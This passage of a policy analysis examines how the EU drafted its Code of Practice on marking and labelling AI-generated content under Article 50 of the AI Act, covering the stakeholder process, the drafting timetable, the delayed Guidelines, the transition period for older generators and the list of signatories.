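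In 2024 the AI Office gave model providers separate workshops with the Chairs, on the grounds that they were the main addressees of the GPAI Code, and promised to share the minutes with everyone else. For the Code on AI-generated content, the Commission says that it invited all participants and observers to the plenaries, working group meetings and thematic workshops. This is formally more equal, but the University of Pisa also mentions "bilateral discussions" with stakeholders, without saying who took part, so some stakeholders may have had more access to the Chairs than others.

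### Criticism of the process

In spring 2025, several AI Board members wanted more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods for the GPAI Code, according to minutes published by the European Commission. Their complaints are not evidence of the same problem in the later drafting of the code on AI-generated content.

WITNESS was the most critical of the participants in the later process who published their views, but it objected to the content of the second draft, not to access or the balance of interests. For example, it wanted signatories to publish summaries of their compliance work and test results. It also urged the experts to keep a requirement to build marking into open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argued that without this requirement, people who use such models informally to spread disinformation would face no obstacle.

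The experts wrote in the first draft that they had not had time to work out detailed proposals on every issue. They also accepted that consensus might be impossible on some points, and said that they had tried to balance conflicting views and to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible". The published minutes and list of participants support the claim of transparency. The claim of balance is harder to check, because the drafts do not show who made which comments or why the experts rejected some of them.

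## The kick-off plenary and the timetable

Drafting began with a plenary on 5 November 2025, less than four weeks after the consultation closed. ERA Portal Austria's *EC launches work on a code of practice* (2025) described the meeting as the start of an "inclusive, seven-month, stakeholder-driven process". The AI Office could hardly have allowed more time, because Article 50 would apply from 2 August 2026 and the Commission and the AI Board had to assess the finished Code before then.

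### What participants heard

Rovilos, writing for Credo AI, gives the fullest account by a participant. The AI Office told the plenary that the aim was to counter manipulation, misinformation, fraud and deception. The September questions and answers had already included most of the rest, including that the Code would be voluntary. The AI Office also gave a new date for the Guidelines, the first quarter of 2026, which it did not meet.

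Homo Digitalis reports that participants also met the Chairs and Vice-Chairs and heard some findings from the consultation. Without a published summary, the public probably learned less than the participants did about what respondents had asked for.

Working Group 1 had to decide what feasible, robust and interoperable marking means for each type of content, taking costs into account. Working Group 2 handled the labelling of deepfakes and public-interest text. Both groups worked on Article 50(5), which covers when and how clearly people must be given the information. The split let watermarking and media specialists work in their own fields, and the AI Office scheduled a joint workshop for questions that concerned both groups.

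### The first workshops

The two groups each held a workshop and met for a joint one on 17 and 18 November. At all three, the Chairs and Vice-Chairs presented preliminary ideas and asked for more written input, according to the European Commission's summary. Some participants had already started writing theirs. EASA (2025), a European body for advertising self-regulation, sent Working Group 2 its views on deepfakes and creative works on 13 November, five days before the group's first workshop.

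Working Group 1 discussed whether marking techniques work, whether providers can implement them, whether different companies' tools can read each other's marks, and which standards should apply. Rovilos had expected the Code to offer a "practical menu" of watermarks, signed metadata, cryptographic signatures, and logs or fingerprints, which companies could use alone or in combination. The experts settled on a firmer approach, though it was less demanding than the first draft's. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026) describes two layers, secured metadata and a watermark, with fingerprinting and logging optional.

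The joint workshop considered how marking and labelling connect. Stakeholders discussed cooperation between the companies involved, how much to standardise, and when a label or notice is most useful. In the fake photograph example, a newspaper could check the picture for a mark before printing it, and a social network could display its own notice when its software detects a mark. Both must be able to read the marks, so interoperability matters to many organisations besides the providers in Working Group 1.

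Working Group 2 debated how to treat different degrees of AI involvement. A wholly invented photograph and a genuine one with an altered background both involve AI, but it is not obvious that they should carry the same label. The experts tried to separate fully AI-generated from AI-assisted content in the first draft, then dropped the distinction in the second. This simplified the task for deployers, who no longer had to classify every item, but readers learn less from a single label about what AI did to the picture.

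Participants also worried about information fatigue, where people see so many labels that they stop noticing them. EASA argued that labelling all AI-influenced content would be "no more informative than the absence of disclosure". Technology companies shared the concern, as the title of CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) shows. According to de Champris's *In Pictures* (2026), Professor Joan Barata presented a study at that roundtable proposing that the Code focus on AI systems that pose real risks of deception or impersonation.

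Label fatigue is a reasonable concern, but it is a weak argument against marking because people do not see machine-readable marks. The experts also could not have adopted Barata's proposal, since Article 50(2) covers generated output regardless of risk, with only limited exceptions. The Act already limits mandatory labels to deepfakes and certain texts, so the number of labels people see depends largely on how broadly the Commission defines a deepfake, which was a question for the Guidelines. Industry's case would be stronger if platforms turned every mark into a visible notice, because the marking rule could then produce the flood of labels that EASA feared.

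### The plan and the outcome

The AI Office revised its timetable before drafting started. The call for expression of interest set a start in October 2025 and about ten months of work, which would have ended roughly when the duties began to apply. In the accompanying questions and answers, the European Commission instead scheduled the opening plenary for early November and said the work would end "no later than the beginning of June 2026". These answers include the extended application deadline of 9 October, so they probably reflect the later plan.

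The November launch included a timetable for the drafts. *European Commission Announces Work On Code Of Practice* (Liebermann, 2025) lists the first draft for December, the second for around March, and the final text for May to June. The table compares these plans with the dates recorded by Digital Policy Alert and the Commission.

| Step | Announced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start of drafting | October 2025, then early November | 5 November 2025 |
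| First draft of the Code | December 2025 | 17 December 2025 |
| Second draft of the Code | Around March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| Final Code | By the beginning of June 2026, then May to June | 10 June 2026 |
| Guidelines | First quarter of 2026 | Draft on 8 May, final text on 20 July 2026 |
| Duties apply | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December for marking by older systems |

The experts kept almost exactly to the schedule for the Code, finishing about a week late on the strictest reading of "the beginning of June". They did this by working fast at the start. The first draft appeared six weeks after the plenary and a month after the first workshop. ERA Portal Austria's *EC publishes first draft of Code of Practice* (2026) still gave June as the target for the final text.

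Participants had 37 days over the Christmas period, from 17 December to 23 January, to comment on the first draft, and 25 days to comment on the second. The AI Office held further workshops in January and a third round of meetings in the spring. According to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, industry, civil society and researchers still disagreed after the third round about how strict the requirements for disclosure and detection should be. The experts then had little time to choose between these positions.

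### The late Guidelines

The Commission did much worse with its own document, the Guidelines, and had not published even a draft by the end of the first quarter. It released one on 8 May and accepted comments until 3 June, a week before the final Code appeared. This left the experts little chance to adjust the Code in response to comments on the Commission's definitions.

After publishing the Code, the European Commission promised only that the Guidelines would appear before 2 August. It published them on 20 July. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) describes them as the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of Article 50.

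Formal adoption had to wait for the translations, and its date is less clear. The Commission had presumably completed it by 2 December, when a version was available in the EU's Official Journal.

The experts' first draft left open whether software code had to be marked. Because of the delay, a company that sells a coding assistant could not be sure of the answer until less than two weeks before the duty applied. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers based on the final Guidelines, excludes source code from the marking duty, along with short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. The exclusion for short sequences seems much narrower than the 30-word threshold that industry had proposed. If code had been included, a company that had waited for certainty would have had almost no time to build a marking system.

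### Four more months for older systems

On 19 November 2025, two weeks after the plenary and one day after the workshops, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. From then on, the participants were drafting a Code for duties whose starting date might change.

The original proposal would have given providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 six more months to start marking, until 2 February 2027, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains. The final law gives them four more months. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council justified the transition as a way to let these providers adapt "within a reasonable time without disrupting the market".

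Companies also had to wait a long time for certainty about this. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the political agreement to 7 May, Parliament's approval to 16 June and the Council's to 29 June. The amendment reached the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* fairly calls this "the very last minute". Providers could plan on the December date from May onwards, but the August deadline remained in law until late July.

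The new Article 111(4) postpones only the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only for systems placed on the market before 2 August. If the image company in the earlier example launched its generator in spring 2026, it had until 2 December to mark the images. A competitor that launched a generator in September had to mark images from the first day, so the transition favoured established companies over new ones. The political campaign still had to label a deepfake from 2 August, whichever generator it used, and chatbot providers had to tell people from that date that they were dealing with AI.

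If a private supporter used the older generator to make a fake picture of the politician in October, during the transition, Article 50 did not require the company to mark it or the supporter to label it. The Act also did not require anyone to go back and label content made before 2 August, although the European Commission encourages deployers to do so where possible.

Providers change their generators frequently, but it is unclear from Article 111(4) whether a heavily revised generator still counts as an old one. According to the recitals, a significant change to the design of a high-risk system ends its grace period, but Article 111(4) has no comparable rule for generative systems.

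The transition is now over. In *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, published on 2 December 2026, Jarovsky (2026) reminded providers of older systems that they too could now be fined for unmarked output. A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect the same day.

### Approval and signatures

The assessment of the Code ended on 9 July, four weeks after publication, and found that the Code adequately covers the obligations in Article 50(2), (4) and (5). Organisations that wanted to be on the first list of signatories had until 6 p.m. on 22 July to submit a form signed by someone authorised to bind them. They had only two days to read the final Guidelines before committing, though they could join later.

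About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and about half of them were small and recent companies. By 18 November, 266 had signed. Section 1, on marking, had 103 signatories and Section 2, on labelling, had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both.

Most of the best-known AI developers signed Section 1, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, signed both sections. xAI, Midjourney, Amazon and Adobe are not listed as signatories, but they may still mark their output. Adobe, for example, was one of the founders of C2PA. Some of the 103 signatories of Section 1 do not make generators, because the Commission also lets companies that sell marking and detection tools sign it.

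The signatories of Section 2 are more varied and include Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors and the Lithuanian news site Delfi. Many are in advertising. Fourteen of the entries are local offices of two agency brands, McCann and Universal Media, so the total somewhat overstates the number of separate businesses. The signatories are also a tiny fraction of the organisations that might publish a deepfake or an AI-written article. A few large developers can mark a great many images by following the code, but labelling depends on thousands of separate deployers, most of which have not signed.

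### Was there enough time?

Industry and civil society argued in public much more about what the Code should require than about how long the drafting should take. The clearest complaints about the drafting time came from the experts, in both of their drafts. The silence of other participants is only weak evidence that they were satisfied, because a small charity that struggled to comment over Christmas may have had no time to write about it.

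The time left for compliance is easier to criticise. In November 2025 Rovilos wrote that organisations would have "less than a year" between the completion of the Code and the start of the duties. They ended up with 53 days. That may be enough to design a label and train staff to use it, but it is very little time to build a robust watermark into an image generator and test it, even for a company that had followed the drafts. The EU legislature effectively accepted this when it gave older systems until December, almost six months after the final Code.

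Labelling requires less engineering than marking, but deployers first have to know which pictures and texts need a label, and the Commission settled its position on that only on 20 July. Deployers depended most on the document setting out that position, which came last, but the legislature gave extra time only to providers, whose main technical instructions were ready in June.
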